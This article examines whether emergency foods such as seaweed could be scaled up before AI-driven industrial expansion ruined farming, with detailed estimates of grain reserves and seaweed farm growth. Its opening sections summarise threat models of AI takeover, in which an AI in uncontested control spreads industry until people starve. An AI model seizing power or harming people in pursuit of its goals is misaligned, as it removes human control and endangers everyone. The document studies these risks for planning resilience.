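# Could emergency foods be scaled up before AI-driven industrial growth ruins farming?

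## What is being compared, and why it matters

Resilient foods, such as seaweed and sugar made from wood, are foods that people could produce in large amounts, and soon enough to matter, after ordinary farming had failed. Researchers have studied them since 2014, mostly as insurance against disasters that darken the sky, such as nuclear war, very large volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about a different way for farming to fail. Machines run by AI could build more machines, factories and power plants with little human labour, and this expansion could continue until the planet could no longer feed its people. Whether resilient foods could fill the gap depends on whether people could scale up production faster than the industry expanded.

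The wider argument about AI and extinction reached the general public in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among people who had just learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. These estimates don't specify how people would die. Starvation is one possibility, and it can be checked against published figures on food.

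### The survivor argument and the reply

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mainly on short-term political and economic questions, and the other 89 were experts. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

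The sceptical teams relied heavily on logistical arguments. One wrote that "killing all but 5,000 humans is incredibly difficult", because an AI would have to spend enormous resources tracking people down, which it would do only if it were aiming at extinction. Another pointed to the Sahara's two million inhabitants and to some ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes who don't rely on anything the rest of the world makes. A third said an AI would have no reason to exterminate such groups because, like raccoons, they pose no threat. Forecasters also cited human ingenuity and people's long record of adapting to massive changes in conditions.

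Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research institute RAND Corporation, started from much the same hypothesis. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he describes how his team of three tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. Nuclear weapons would most likely leave survivors, but a combination of pathogens might kill everyone, as might a few hundred million tonnes of the most potent greenhouse gases. Vermeer holds that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. His team asked only whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, and did not examine industrial growth pursued for other purposes.

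*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, replies that remote peoples would still have to live with the side effects of an AI's industry. A nuclear explosion is limited by its blast radius and a pandemic by people's antibodies, but an AI in uncontested control of the world could keep expanding its industry until it ran short of matter and energy. Data centres, factories and power plants might cover the land, and their waste heat might scorch it. A village in the Sahara could lose its wells even if the AI never targeted it. Some forecasters in the tournament made the same point. One team imagined an AI that stripped oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding, and another imagined one that cooled the planet to suit its servers.

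Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a version in which people starve although no one plans to kill them. Robots become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. In one region after another, farming then earns less than covering the same fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. People protest, but they have lost their economic and political influence, and most of them starve within a few years after farming is abandoned worldwide. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid and give no acreage or growth rate for it.

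In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that industrial expansion would kill everyone if AIs held all power and had no motive to spare people. But he thinks even a faint motive might be enough to save them, because he guesses that sparing people would delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. If a takeover happens, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at about 15%, and of extinction from all causes at about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He also allows for the possibility that an AI destroys the biosphere but keeps people alive in a shelter. Those people would live entirely on food from outside ordinary farming.

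Levin raises a different objection in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, which is that people would fight back. He argues that they would die passively as industry spread around them only if they lost all their power almost at once. Whether an AI would leave people the means to respond is a separate, hard question. If it did, the outcome would depend on timing, and there are at least some numbers on that.

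The tournament's median forecasts do little to settle this question. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. Forecasters who were wrong about the pace of AI may still be right about survivors, but their error is a reason to examine their argument rather than defer to them.

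The argument's threshold of 5,000 people needs careful handling. At 2,100 kilocalories each, 5,000 people need about as much energy a day as 2.6 tonnes of sugar contains, while eight billion need the equivalent of 4.2 million tonnes. A few fishing villages could meet the smaller need with no new technology, as long as the sea and the climate stayed habitable. Resilient foods are relevant to feeding the eight billion. Showing that a remnant would survive therefore doesn't show whether most people would eat.

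### Where resilient foods come from

The field began in 2011, when David Denkenberger, an engineer, read a paper suggesting that fungi would survive a global catastrophe and perhaps prepare the planet for some future intelligent species. According to ALLFED, the organisation he later co-founded, he wondered whether people could eat the mushrooms and survive instead. Denkenberger and Pearce (2014) developed the idea in a book, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*. They compared the calories that all of humanity needs for five years with what people could get by converting existing vegetation and fossil fuels into food. They considered options such as bacteria that digest natural gas, food pressed from leaves, and enzymes that break down plant fibre, and estimated how quickly production of each could grow. They objected that the traditional answer, storing more food, would take a long time to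 provide enough for everyone, and would meanwhile raise food prices and kill some of the poor.

Ray Taylor, who had worked on disaster response as a medic in Madagascar, read the book and got in touch. In 2017, he and Denkenberger founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). Its researchers first used the term "alternative foods" and later switched to "resilient foods".

García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, review what the field has learned since. They set three tests for a resilient food:

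1. It must reliably feed a significant part of the world's population.
2. Its producers must be able to keep output high throughout the catastrophe, when resources are scarce.
3. Production must grow fast enough for the food to be available before stored food runs out.

Mushrooms show how hard the first test is to pass. The 2021 world harvest of 44 million tonnes covered only about 0.2% of the food energy people need, because mushrooms are mostly water. They are also expensive and take a lot of energy to produce per calorie. García Martínez and colleagues now value them more for vitamins and minerals. The third test sets a deadline of around six months, based on the review's estimate of food stocks.

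Four foods have attracted enough study for a comparison of speeds:

- Seaweed grows quickly in coastal water on lines that need little more than ropes, buoys, anchors and boats.
- Fibre sugar is edible sugar that producers obtain by breaking down the cellulose and hemicellulose in wood, straw or leaves.
- Single-cell protein is a protein-rich flour of microbes, which multiply in tanks on an energy source such as natural gas or hydrogen.
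- Leaf protein concentrate is protein that workers press out of green leaves, then precipitate and dry.

How fast any of these foods could be scaled up is an open question. In *Resilient foods*, Jehn (2024) notes that some papers estimate how long it would take to reach a meaningful share of food production, but he considers the feasibility "still quite unclear". Some of the high-tech foods have never been produced on a large scale.

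### Measuring the two speeds

A food's share of calorie needs is the energy it supplies divided by the energy everyone needs, which is about 2,100 kilocalories per person per day. Fishing, for example, supplies about 35 kilocalories per person per day, or 1.7% of the need. The same catch covers about 7% of the world's protein requirement, so calorie share understates what some foods contribute. Calories are still the right place to start, because people who lack energy starve first.

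Ramp-up time is the time from the decision to respond until a food supplies a stated share of those needs. The share has to be given with the time, because a food that reaches 5% of needs in six months may take years to reach 50%, or may never get there. Ramp-up time doesn't include delays before the decision, so a government that hesitates for four months adds four months of hunger or lost reserves without changing the ramp-up time. Published ramp-up times range from about five months to several years.

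On the industrial side the basic measure is doubling time, the time in which a growing quantity becomes twice as large. With a constant doubling time,

size after time *t* = starting size × 2^(*t* ÷ doubling time).

Suppose that industry covers 1% of the world's farmland and doubles its area every year. It covers 2% after one year, 4% after two and 16% after four, when five-sixths of the fields are still open. It takes the rest in the next 32 months. If it doubled every three months instead, going from 16% to all of the farmland would take about eight months. These figures are only illustrative, because estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow differ enormously, and taking land is only one of the ways industry might ruin crops. The date of the decision matters so much because response time, meaning the interval between the start of the food response and the loss of most harvests,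 shrinks in proportion to the doubling time.

Put together, these measures give a condition for feeding everyone:

*new food + remaining harvests + food drawn from reserves must at least equal the food needed, in every month.*

Food supply has to meet needs in every month because reserves can run out before production catches up. Suppose all harvests stop at once, reserves hold six months of food, and resilient foods supply 5% of needs in the first month, 10% in the second, and so on. The reserves run out during the eighth month, when resilient foods cover only 40% of needs. A study that reported only the final output would make this look like a success, because resilient foods could feed the whole world by the twentieth month.

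Passing the test for the world as a whole is necessary but would not guarantee that everyone ate, because the food also has to reach people. García Martínez and colleagues cite modelling of a severe nuclear winter in which the loss of international food trade caused famine among 32% to 85% of the population, even with various resilient foods in production.

### A different disaster

Most of the food studies assume a sudden loss of sunlight, and none assumes an expanding industry. The usual worst case is a nuclear war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In models of this case, staple crop production falls by up to about 90% in the worst year. The other standard scenario is a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, which would deprive farmers of fertiliser, pesticides and machinery but not sunlight. In their review, Juan García Martínez and colleagues say AI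 might help cause one of these disasters through cyberattacks, new biological weapons or a higher risk of nuclear war. García Martínez has since told Protein Production Technology, a trade magazine, that worrying trends in AI were the main change he had seen in about seven years of this work.

Applying the published ramp-up times to automated industrial expansion is therefore an extrapolation, and it is safer for some foods than for others. Jehn starts by asking, "resilient against what?" Single-cell protein needs a working electricity grid but no sunlight, while simple greenhouses need sunlight but no grid. Seaweed can grow with weak light and simple equipment, so it does well in both of the standard scenarios. Under industrial expansion, unlike in either scenario, electricity and machinery would be plentiful, though possibly committed to other uses, while plants would have less and less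 room. Moving hardy crops towards the tropics, one of the main responses to nuclear winter, would achieve little if solar panels already occupied the land.

The timing also differs. After a nuclear war, governments would know within days that harvests were going to fail, and the new foods would be needed only for the years it took the soot to clear. Industrial expansion might give earlier signs, but no obvious day to begin the response. If nobody stopped it, farming would not recover, and the new foods would have to replace it permanently.

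## Estimating how long food reserves would last

Until new foods arrived, people would have to live on whatever farmers still harvested and on food reserves (stored edible stocks). Researchers usually put these reserves at four to six months of world consumption. *Rapid repurposing of pulp and paper mills, biorefineries, and breweries* (Throup, García Martínez and colleagues, 2021) takes the full range from a 2015 paper by Baum and colleagues. The six-month deadline in the review by García Martínez and colleagues comes from Denkenberger and Pearce's 2014 book. Both sources are more than ten years old, but current stock figures give much the same range, and working through the calculation shows where the low and high estimates come from.

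### From tonnes to months

Cereals are the place to start, because they keep for years when dry and because two agencies count them every month. One is the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. FAO (2026) forecasts how much cereal the world will have left when the current seasons close in 2027. A Russian news agency's report, ПРАЙМ's *ФАО вновь повысила прогноз запасов зерновых на конец сезона* (2026), gives the latest figure, which FAO raised on 4 December to a record 979.9 million tonnes. On the same day FAO forecast that the world would use 2,974 million tonnes this season. Dividing the stocks by monthly use gives

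979.9 ÷ (2,974 ÷ 12) = 4.0 months.

The stocks would last that long if all harvests stopped and everyone, including livestock farmers and ethanol producers, kept using cereals as they do now. If the grain went only to people, at 2,100 kilocalories a day each and about 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, eight billion people would need 146 million tonnes a month, and the stocks would last 6.7 months. Throup and colleagues assume a somewhat higher requirement, equivalent to 1.7 billion tonnes of carbohydrate a year, at which the stocks would last almost exactly six months.

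The choice of divisor alone can therefore produce the whole range. A six-month figure reached this way already assumes that no grain goes to animals or fuel, so adding extra time for diverting animal feed counts the same grain twice.

Soybeans add to the cereal reserves. The US Department of Agriculture's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026) puts soybean stocks at the end of this season at 124.3 million tonnes, which contain enough energy for about one more month. Sugar, root crops, tinned food and food in kitchen cupboards would add some more. But some grain is always on ships or in mills, and shops would start running out before all of it was gone.

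Reserves are also high by recent standards. Early in 2026, FAO expected the ratio of cereal stocks to use to reach its highest level since 2001. A run of poor harvests could bring the estimate of how long reserves would last back below four months.

### When and where the grain is in store

Both agencies calculate their totals by adding up what each country will have left at the end of its own season, just before the new crop comes in. Each country's stocks are near their lowest then, and the dates differ between countries, so the world almost always has more grain in store than the published figure.

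Food stocks can vary greatly within a year. American farmers and traders began the 2025/26 season with 39 million tonnes of maize and harvested another 432 million. USDA (2026) estimated that 54 million tonnes would be left at the end of the season. If every country harvested once a year and used its crop evenly, average world stocks would equal world end-of-season stocks plus half a harvest, or about 2,500 million tonnes. That is ten months of current use. Many rice and maize growers harvest more than once a year, so the true average is lower.

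A sudden disaster in November, when northern stores are full, would therefore leave people much better off than one in May. For a slow decline over several seasons, the end-of-season figure is the better guide, because the grain above that level is from the last harvest and people will eat it before the next one.

The stocks are also very unevenly spread. USDA's June 2026 estimates for the end of the 2025/26 seasons allow a comparison for wheat, rice and coarse grains (maize, barley, sorghum and similar crops) together:

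| | Stocks (million tonnes) | Yearly use (million tonnes) | Months of current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 811 | 2,975 | 3.3 |
| China | 407 | 648 | 7.5 |
| World outside China | 404 | 2,328 | 2.1 |
| United States | 84 | 381 | 2.7 |
| European Union | 33 | 270 | 1.4 |

China holds half of the world's cereal stocks. India has another 53 million tonnes of rice and 22 million tonnes of wheat. Nigeria, which imports nearly all its wheat, has about two weeks' supply of it. These estimates are approximate: USDA's world total is about 150 million tonnes below FAO's for the same point in the cycle, a difference equal to 18 days of world use. That difference is far too small to explain the contrast between China and the rest of the world.

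### When some harvests continue

Harvests might fall without stopping altogether. Reserves then have to cover only the difference between what people need and what farmers still produce:

*months of cover = stocks ÷ (monthly need − continuing monthly production).*

If farmers produce half of the food people need, people use half a month's worth of stored food each month, so six months of stocks last twelve months. If farmers produce 80%, people use only a fifth of a month's worth of stored food each month.

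| Continuing production, as a share of need | Cover from six months of stocks | Cover from four months of stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 8 months |
| 80% | 30 months | 20 months |

The formula assumes that production stays level. If it is falling, the answer is too high, and only a month-by-month calculation will do.

The percentages refer to human need, which is well below a normal harvest. FAO expects a cereal crop of 3,000 million tonnes this year, which contains about 1.7 times the energy that everyone needs. Half of that crop would still supply 86% of the need if people ate all of it. How long the reserves then lasted would depend almost entirely on what else people did with the grain:

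- If people, animals and industry kept using cereals at today's rate, FAO's 980 million tonnes would run out in eight months.
- If all the grain went to people but they wasted a quarter of it, the stocks would last 14 months.
- If people wasted nothing, the stocks would last nearly four years.

The last figure is sensitive to small changes because it comes from dividing a large stock by a small monthly gap. Slightly worse harvests or slightly more waste would cut it by years. But the same halved harvest could lead to famine within a year or to a few hard but survivable years, depending on how quickly people stopped feeding grain to animals.

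### Diverting feed and fuel crops

Animal feed takes 36% of the calories and 53% of the protein in the world's crops, according to a 2013 study by Cassidy and colleagues that García Martínez and colleagues cite. Biofuels and other non-food uses take another 9% of the calories. A chicken needs about eight calories of feed for each calorie of food it yields, and cattle need more than 30. As a result, only about 59% of crop calories now reach people, 55% directly and the rest as meat, milk and eggs. Cassidy and colleagues calculated that growing crops only for people would raise the available calories by about 70%, enough for some four billion more people.

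In some countries the effect is much larger. Argentina's crops contain enough calories for about 600 million people, 13 times its population, but meat and biofuel production reduce the net supply to enough for about 110 million. García Martínez and colleagues report that in the severe nuclear winter case, Argentina could not feed its own people without changing those industries. If it stopped using crops for meat and biofuel, it could feed almost four times its population.

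The 70% gain applies to harvests, so it shrinks as they do. Once harvests have stopped, diversion adds no food and only prevents animals from eating the reserves, which they would do quickly. USDA estimates that farmers fed animals 1,156 million tonnes of wheat and coarse grains in 2025/26, or 96 million tonnes a month. That monthly amount would feed everyone in the world for 20 days. Even if all of it went to chickens, the most efficient case above, each month of delay would lose more than 17 days of food after allowing for the meat and eggs.

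Reducing livestock numbers would take months, though. García Martínez and colleagues doubt that slaughterhouses could speed up much, because the stages of the meat industry depend closely on one another. They think it would be easier to cut breeding sharply and keep slaughtering at the normal rate. Livestock numbers would then fall as the remaining animals reached slaughter weight. Broiler chickens take about six weeks, so most would be gone within two or three months. Sows are pregnant for nearly four months and their piglets take about six more to fatten, so the last pigs would reach normal weight some ten months after the last mating. Grazing animals could move from feedlots to pasture, as long as industry had not taken over the pasture too. García Martínez and colleagues call for pilot tests of how fast breeding could stop, so any timetable is still a guess.

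If governments acted at once and feed use fell steadily to zero over six months, animals would still eat 289 million tonnes of grain, about two months of food for everyone. A three-month delay would double that to 578 million tonnes, or 59% of FAO's stocks. Prices would probably prevent the worst of this. García Martínez and colleagues cite economic modelling of nuclear winter and experience in the Second World War as evidence that farmers would cut back on feed when grain became scarce. Governments could make the change faster. They would also have to replace the vitamin B12, iron and other nutrients that many people get from animal products.

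Grain is easier to divert from biofuels than from livestock, which have to keep eating. American producers turned about 5.2 billion bushels of maize into fuel in 2022, enough to feed 600 million people. In the United States, biofuels provide only about 5% as much energy as petroleum fuels, but the crops used to make them contain twice the calories that the population needs. The obstacle is legal, because most governments that require biofuel set a fixed volume regardless of the harvest, so a shortage can reduce only the supply of food and feed. García Martínez and colleagues propose rules that would relax the requirement when prices are very high. They call this a "virtual stock" because it would release grain in an emergency without the grain having to be stored.

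### Wasting less

Around 13% of food is lost before it reaches consumers, and shops, restaurants and households waste another 19%. Households account for about 60% of that waste, and much of it could stop as soon as high prices gave people a reason to be careful. García Martínez and colleagues cite a price elasticity of −1.49, meaning a 1% rise in price cuts food waste by about 1.5%. They expect waste after harvest to fall from 24–29% to about 6–10% if prices triple.

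Cutting waste from 27% to 8% would make the reserves last more than a month longer, 6.2 months instead of 4.9. With no waste, they would last 6.7 months. This reduction assumes that an elasticity estimated at ordinary prices would still hold if prices tripled, which is uncertain. High prices are also a harsh way to save food, because some people would eat too little. Rationing could be fairer. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate by Rivers and colleagues that rationing, diversion, careful stock management and less waste could together raise food supply in a severe nuclear winter from 15% to 51% of needs.

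### Hoarding, export bans and spoilage

Panic buying could undo much of this. If a quarter of the world's people each bought an extra six months of food, they would take 219 million tonnes off the market, or 22% of FAO's estimate of world stocks. Hoarders would eventually eat most of that food, so the total food supply would hardly change, but other people would run out sooner. Governments might prevent some of the buying by introducing rations and price controls early, but they might set it off if they announced a long emergency without a plan for sharing food.

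Countries can hoard food by banning exports. Without trade, a country with two weeks of wheat can't rely on the world average of three to four months. If China kept its reserves at home, everyone else would have about two months of food at current rates of use. India accounts for 39% of the world's rice exports, and it banned exports of most white rice in 2023 to hold down prices at home. Grain can also get stuck in exporting countries without a ban. USDA expects Russia's wheat exports to fall to a five-year low this season because the conflict around the Black Sea has disrupted shipping. FAO gives export disruptions in Russia and Ukraine as one reason why world stocks are rising, so part of the new record stocks is grain that importers can't easily get.

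Spoilage is a smaller problem over a few months than over several years. If 1% of the grain spoiled every month, an illustrative rate, a six-month reserve would lose only a few days of food. Over five years, the same rate would destroy 45% of a stock that nobody replaced. Losses depend heavily on dryers, metal silos and airtight storage, which are scarcest in poor countries. Meat from a mass slaughter would spoil far sooner than grain unless workers could freeze, dry or salt it.

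### The argument over larger stocks

Throup and colleagues share Denkenberger and Pearce's objection that storing more food would hurt the poor. They also argue that storing enough for a nuclear winter, which they expect to disrupt farming for about six years, would be exorbitantly expensive. A rough calculation supports them on cost. Six years of human need is 10.5 billion tonnes of cereals, more than ten times current stocks. At the price USDA forecasts for American maize, $4.70 a bushel or about $185 a tonne, the grain alone would cost $1.9 trillion. Silos would add to the bill, as would the price rise caused by such large purchases. Governments that set aside a tenth of every harvest would need 35 years to collect that much grain.

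Supporters of larger stocks can reply that reserves only have to last until new foods take over, not for six years. If resilient foods met another five percentage points of food needs each month, as in the earlier example, the shortfalls would total 9.5 months of food. Six months' worth is already in storage, so the remaining 3.5 months would require 511 million tonnes, costing about $95 billion at the same price. Buying that much over ten years would take 1.7% of each harvest. Stored grain would also be available from the first day, unlike food from untested factories.

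China has already shown that large reserves are possible. It holds 407 million tonnes, down from 451 million two years earlier. But the objection about the poor still applies at this smaller scale. Buying 51 million tonnes a year would take a tenth of the grain that countries now trade, which would raise prices for importers unless governments bought mainly after good harvests.

The smaller target also depends on new foods eventually meeting the whole need. If they levelled off at 60% of it and farming never recovered, an extra 3.5 months of reserves would cover the remaining 40% for less than nine months.

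## Estimating how fast seaweed farming could grow

Seaweed needs the least industry of the four foods, because farmers can grow it without land or a factory. The main estimate of how fast seaweed farming could grow comes from *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (Jehn et al., 2024), which found that farms in tropical seas could produce the equivalent of 45% of human food demand in around nine to 14 months, even after a nuclear war. If all harvests had stopped, food reserves would run out before then. People could eat only about a third of that seaweed, so the 45% overstates how much of the food gap it would fill.

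### How the model works

The estimate comes from two linked computer models. The first calculates how fast *Gracilaria tikvahiae*, an edible red seaweed, would grow in each part of the ocean. According to the documentation for its code, ALLFED's *Seaweed-Growth-Model*, it combines James and Boriah's (2010) growth equations with Harrison and colleagues' (2022) simulations of the ocean after a nuclear war. It then groups areas with similar growth into zones.

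Seaweed growth varies greatly by location. *Seaweed cultivation* (Hinge, Grilo and colleagues, 2025) used the same growth rates to estimate costs in the severe nuclear winter case. It puts growth at more than 20% a day in the very best places and about 5–15% a day in the best quarter. Nearly all the good sites lie within 25 degrees of the equator. China and its neighbours, which are large producers today, would have much lower yields. Jehn and colleagues also found that seaweed grew faster after a larger war, because increased ocean mixing brought up more nutrients from below.

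The second model simulates how farms are built. Builders add new farm area every day, slowly at first and then faster, until the rate levels off. Workers stock the new area with seaweed and harvest each plot once it reaches a set density. According to the program's documentation, *Seaweed Scale-Up Model*, the harvest goes first to stock empty new farms, and only the rest is available for use. Food output is therefore low in the early months, even while total seaweed grows quickly. Jehn and colleagues conclude that the main limit is how fast people can build farms.

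### How the estimate changed

Earlier estimates were more optimistic. In *David Denkenberger on using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone*, a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Denkenberger said seaweed could reach 160% of human calorie needs in less than a year. The preprint of Jehn and colleagues' paper, *Seaweed as a resilient food solution after a nuclear war*, reduced this to 70% in around seven to 16 months. Jehn, Dingal and colleagues (2023) presented the 70% figure at a conference that April, in *Seaweed as a resilient food solution in nuclear winter*. The final version of the paper, published in January 2024, gives 45% in nine to 14 months. Both figures still circulate because a co-author's institute at the University of the Philippines announced the published paper with the older 70% figure and a time of seven to 13 months.

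The summaries of the two versions don't explain the drop from 70% to 45%. Part of it may come from the model's separate limits on how much of the world's food, animal feed and biofuel seaweed can replace, which are listed on the reference page for the code, *SeaweedScaleUpModel*. Lowering those limits would reduce the target even if seaweed grew just as fast. But the shortest time to reach the target also rose from seven months to nine, although the target was more than a third smaller. That suggests the researchers also became more cautious about how quickly people could build or stock the farms.

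### How much of it people could eat

ALLFED's infographic *Growing Seaweed to Feed the World During Disasters* lists 15% for food, 10% for feed and 50% for biofuels. These appear to be the shares of each use that seaweed could replace, since they add up to more than 45%. UP MSI's announcement from the Philippines, *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, gives 10–15% of people's diet as the limit for seaweed because of its iodine. Hinge and colleagues consider anything well above 10% difficult without extra processing.

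Iodine limits how much seaweed people can safely eat. Hinge and colleagues assume that dried seaweed contains 2,232 kilocalories per kilogram, so someone who got 10% of their energy from it would eat 94 grams a day. According to the review *Iodine and plant-based diets*, five grams of kelp can contain about 22,000 micrograms of iodine, while the safe upper limit is 600 micrograms a day. At that concentration, 94 grams of kelp would contain nearly 700 times the limit. *Gracilaria* should be safer, because brown seaweeds such as kelp tend to contain the most iodine. But people could only eat 94 grams of it a day and stay within the limit if it contained less than about six micrograms of iodine per gram.

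Boiling removes more iodine from some species than from others. The review *Seaweed's Bioactive Candidate Compounds to Food Industry and Global Food Security* reports that one kelp lost 99% of its iodine to the cooking water. Another brown seaweed lost about three-quarters, a red one a third and a green one a seventh. Even if the kelp in the example above lost 99% of its iodine, a daily serving of 94 grams would still contain about seven times the limit.

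Denkenberger thinks people could safely eat more in an emergency, perhaps getting a quarter of their calories from seaweed. In the interview, he bases this on a group of Peace Corps workers who mistook water-purification tablets for a supplement and took 50 times the upper limit of iodine every day for more than a year. They had only minor, reversible conditions. But this case is little evidence about the risk to infants, pregnant women or people with thyroid disease, and much smaller amounts of iodine can have a measurable effect. *Impact of habitual seaweed consumption on iodine nutrition and thyroid function* studied 49 regular seaweed eaters in Norway, whose median iodine intake was 658 micrograms a day. After six weeks without seaweed, their levels of a thyroid-regulating hormone had fallen significantly.

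Digestion is the other constraint. Seaweed is high in fibre, and people who rarely eat it may lack the gut bacteria that help break it down, so they might get less energy from it than the calorie figure implies. Hinge and colleagues expect people outside East and South-East Asia to adopt it more slowly, including in parts of Africa where it would grow well. But 94 grams of dried *Gracilaria* would provide 9 to 18 grams of protein, a useful amount for people living mainly on starch or sugar.

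If people ate seaweed equal to 15% of their needs, the remaining 30 percentage points would go to animal feed and biofuel. That seaweed would provide people with far fewer calories than it contains. Hinge and colleagues think seaweed feed would suit cattle, sheep and goats best. If beef cattle ate all 30 points, their beef would supply less than one point. Dairy cows convert feed much more efficiently, but most of the energy would still be lost, and seaweed made into biofuel would feed nobody directly. Seaweed could also replace grain used for feed and biofuel, but this would not add to the food supply if governments had already diverted that grain to people, as they would need to do to make reserves last six months.

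The useful figure for the food balance is therefore 10–15%. Seaweed would reach 15% of needs before it reached the full 45%, which would take nine to 14 months. It would still take longer than three to five months, a third of that time, because building starts slowly and the first harvests go back into the sea as seed stock.

How much this would help depends on the remaining harvests. If farmers produced nothing, seaweed that met 15% of needs from the first day would stretch six months of reserves to only seven. If farmers still produced half of what people needed, the same reserves would last 12 months without seaweed and 17 with it.

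### Seaweed can multiply fast enough in good water

In the interview, Denkenberger says several species can grow by 10% a day even in the cold and dim light of a nuclear winter. At that rate the time to double is

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.1 = 7.3 days,

and a hundredfold increase takes 48 days, or about seven weeks. The size of the initial stock matters surprisingly little. If only a tenth as much suitable seaweed were available at the start, farmers would need just 24 more days to catch up.

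On a real farm, crowding slows growth. Hinge and colleagues multiply the growth rate by

exp(−0.513 × (density − 0.4)),

where density is in kilograms of fresh seaweed per square metre. They assume that farmers stock each hectare with 12 tonnes and harvest at 36 tonnes. With this formula, a newly stocked plot grows at about two-thirds of the uncrowded rate, and a plot ready for harvest grows at only a fifth of it. A full cycle takes 29 days where the uncrowded rate is 15% a day, and 96 days where it is 5%.

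These cycles give a more realistic estimate of how quickly farms could expand. Hinge and colleagues, like Jehn and colleagues, assume that storms, grazing animals and harvesting destroy 20% of the crop. Each harvested hectare would then provide enough seaweed to stock 2.4 new ones. A hundredfold increase in farm area would take a little over five cycles, which is five months in the fast zones and nearly 17 in the slower ones.

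Farmers could speed this up by stocking plots more thinly, so that the seaweed kept growing at close to its full rate, but they would then need more rope and space for each tonne. Biology is not the main limit as long as farmers start in the best waters and have plenty of rope.

### Rope, boats and workers

Denkenberger's team found that the main constraint was the capacity to twist fibres into the long ropes on which seaweed grows. That capacity would have to increase 300-fold. He thinks this is easier than it sounds, because factories already make large amounts of synthetic fibre for clothing and other uses, a rope-twisting machine costs only about $10,000, and people have twisted rope in their garages with a drill.

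A 300-fold increase is a little over eight doublings, which would take manufacturers more than eight months if they doubled capacity every month, or about four if they doubled it every two weeks. But Denkenberger gave the 300-fold figure alongside his estimate of 160% of calorie needs. If the need for rope is proportional to output, growing only the 15% that people could eat would take about 28 times today's capacity, or fewer than five doublings. Rope could then be ready several months earlier, as long as manufacturers didn't also try to supply farms for animal feed and fuel.

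Boats seem a smaller problem. Denkenberger points out that many people own one, and that farmers close to shore could use rowing boats. Anchors, buoys and seed stock have received less attention. Seed stock has to reach new farms alive, so places far from existing farms would have to wait for a shipment or start from a small local supply.

Hinge and colleagues' figures give a sense of the total effort. To produce 10% of the world's calorie needs with hand-worked floating plots like those in Indonesia, people would need roughly the following:

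| Requirement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Dried seaweed | 275 million tonnes a year |
| Farm area | 15 million hectares, over 90 times the area in 2015 |
| Farm workers | 16 million, at 44 hours a week |
| Large industrial dryers | 6,200, running all year |
| Coal for drying | 350 million tonnes a year, 4% of world production |

The area and coal figures come from Hinge and colleagues, and the others follow from their assumptions about yields, labour and equipment. Fifteen million hectares is about the size of Bangladesh. To finish in nine months, builders would have to add about 55,000 hectares a day, equal to a third of the world's seaweed farm area in 2015. They would also have to recruit and train millions of people in countries such as Indonesia, Nigeria and India. Machines could replace nearly all of this labour, since a highly mechanised farm needs 65 hours of work per hectare each year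 instead of 2,477. But its equipment costs about $124,000 per hectare, compared with $4,000 for the simple plots.

### Drying and cost

*Gracilaria* is 89% water, so farmers have to dry most of it before they can store or ship it. Drying takes about ten kilowatt-hours per kilogram of dried seaweed, nearly four times the energy people could get from eating it. Farmers in the tropics often dry seaweed in the open air. Hinge and colleagues expect this to fail in most high-yielding areas during a nuclear winter, because the air would be too humid.

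They put the total cost at $400–450 per dry tonne in the cheapest areas, including $170–220 for growing and about $230 for drying. Dried *Gracilaria* recently sold for $300–350 a tonne at farms in Indonesia and China. Producers could supply 10% of the world's calorie needs at no more than $524 a tonne. At that price, a day's calories for one person would cost $0.63, including an allowance for 30% waste but not transport, further processing or retail costs. Even in the cheapest areas, seaweed would cost about three and a half times as much per calorie as maize does now. That would be a low price in a famine, but it helps explain why so few people grow seaweed for calories today.

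Costs rise steeply with output. Hinge and colleagues estimate that producers could make 250 million tonnes of dried seaweed a year at $500 a tonne or less, and 750 million at $1,000 or less. Even the larger amount contains only 27% of the energy that eight billion people need. These estimates assume farms 46 kilometres from a port, in water up to 100 metres deep. To reach Jehn and colleagues' 45%, farmers would have to use more expensive sites or go farther offshore.

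Equipment for the 750 million tonnes would cost about $860 billion. This is less than 1% of world output, but some of the best sites are in poor countries. Madagascar's share would cost 166% of its yearly GDP, so the country would need foreign money and machinery. The estimate already includes a 47% increase in capital costs for round-the-clock construction, but Hinge and colleagues still assume that construction takes a year, with sales only in the six years after that. A cost model doesn't need an exact start date, but seaweed that is cheap to produce may still not be available early.

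### Growing seaweed without a nuclear winter

Automated industrial expansion would change several of these assumptions. Farmers would presumably have full sunlight and could keep using existing farms in China and its neighbours. They could dry more of the crop in the open air, which cost about $51 a tonne in Hinge and colleagues' benchmark study of another tropical seaweed. If farming on land never recovered, owners could spread the cost of machinery over its normal 20-year life, making mechanised farms much cheaper than in a seven-year disaster.

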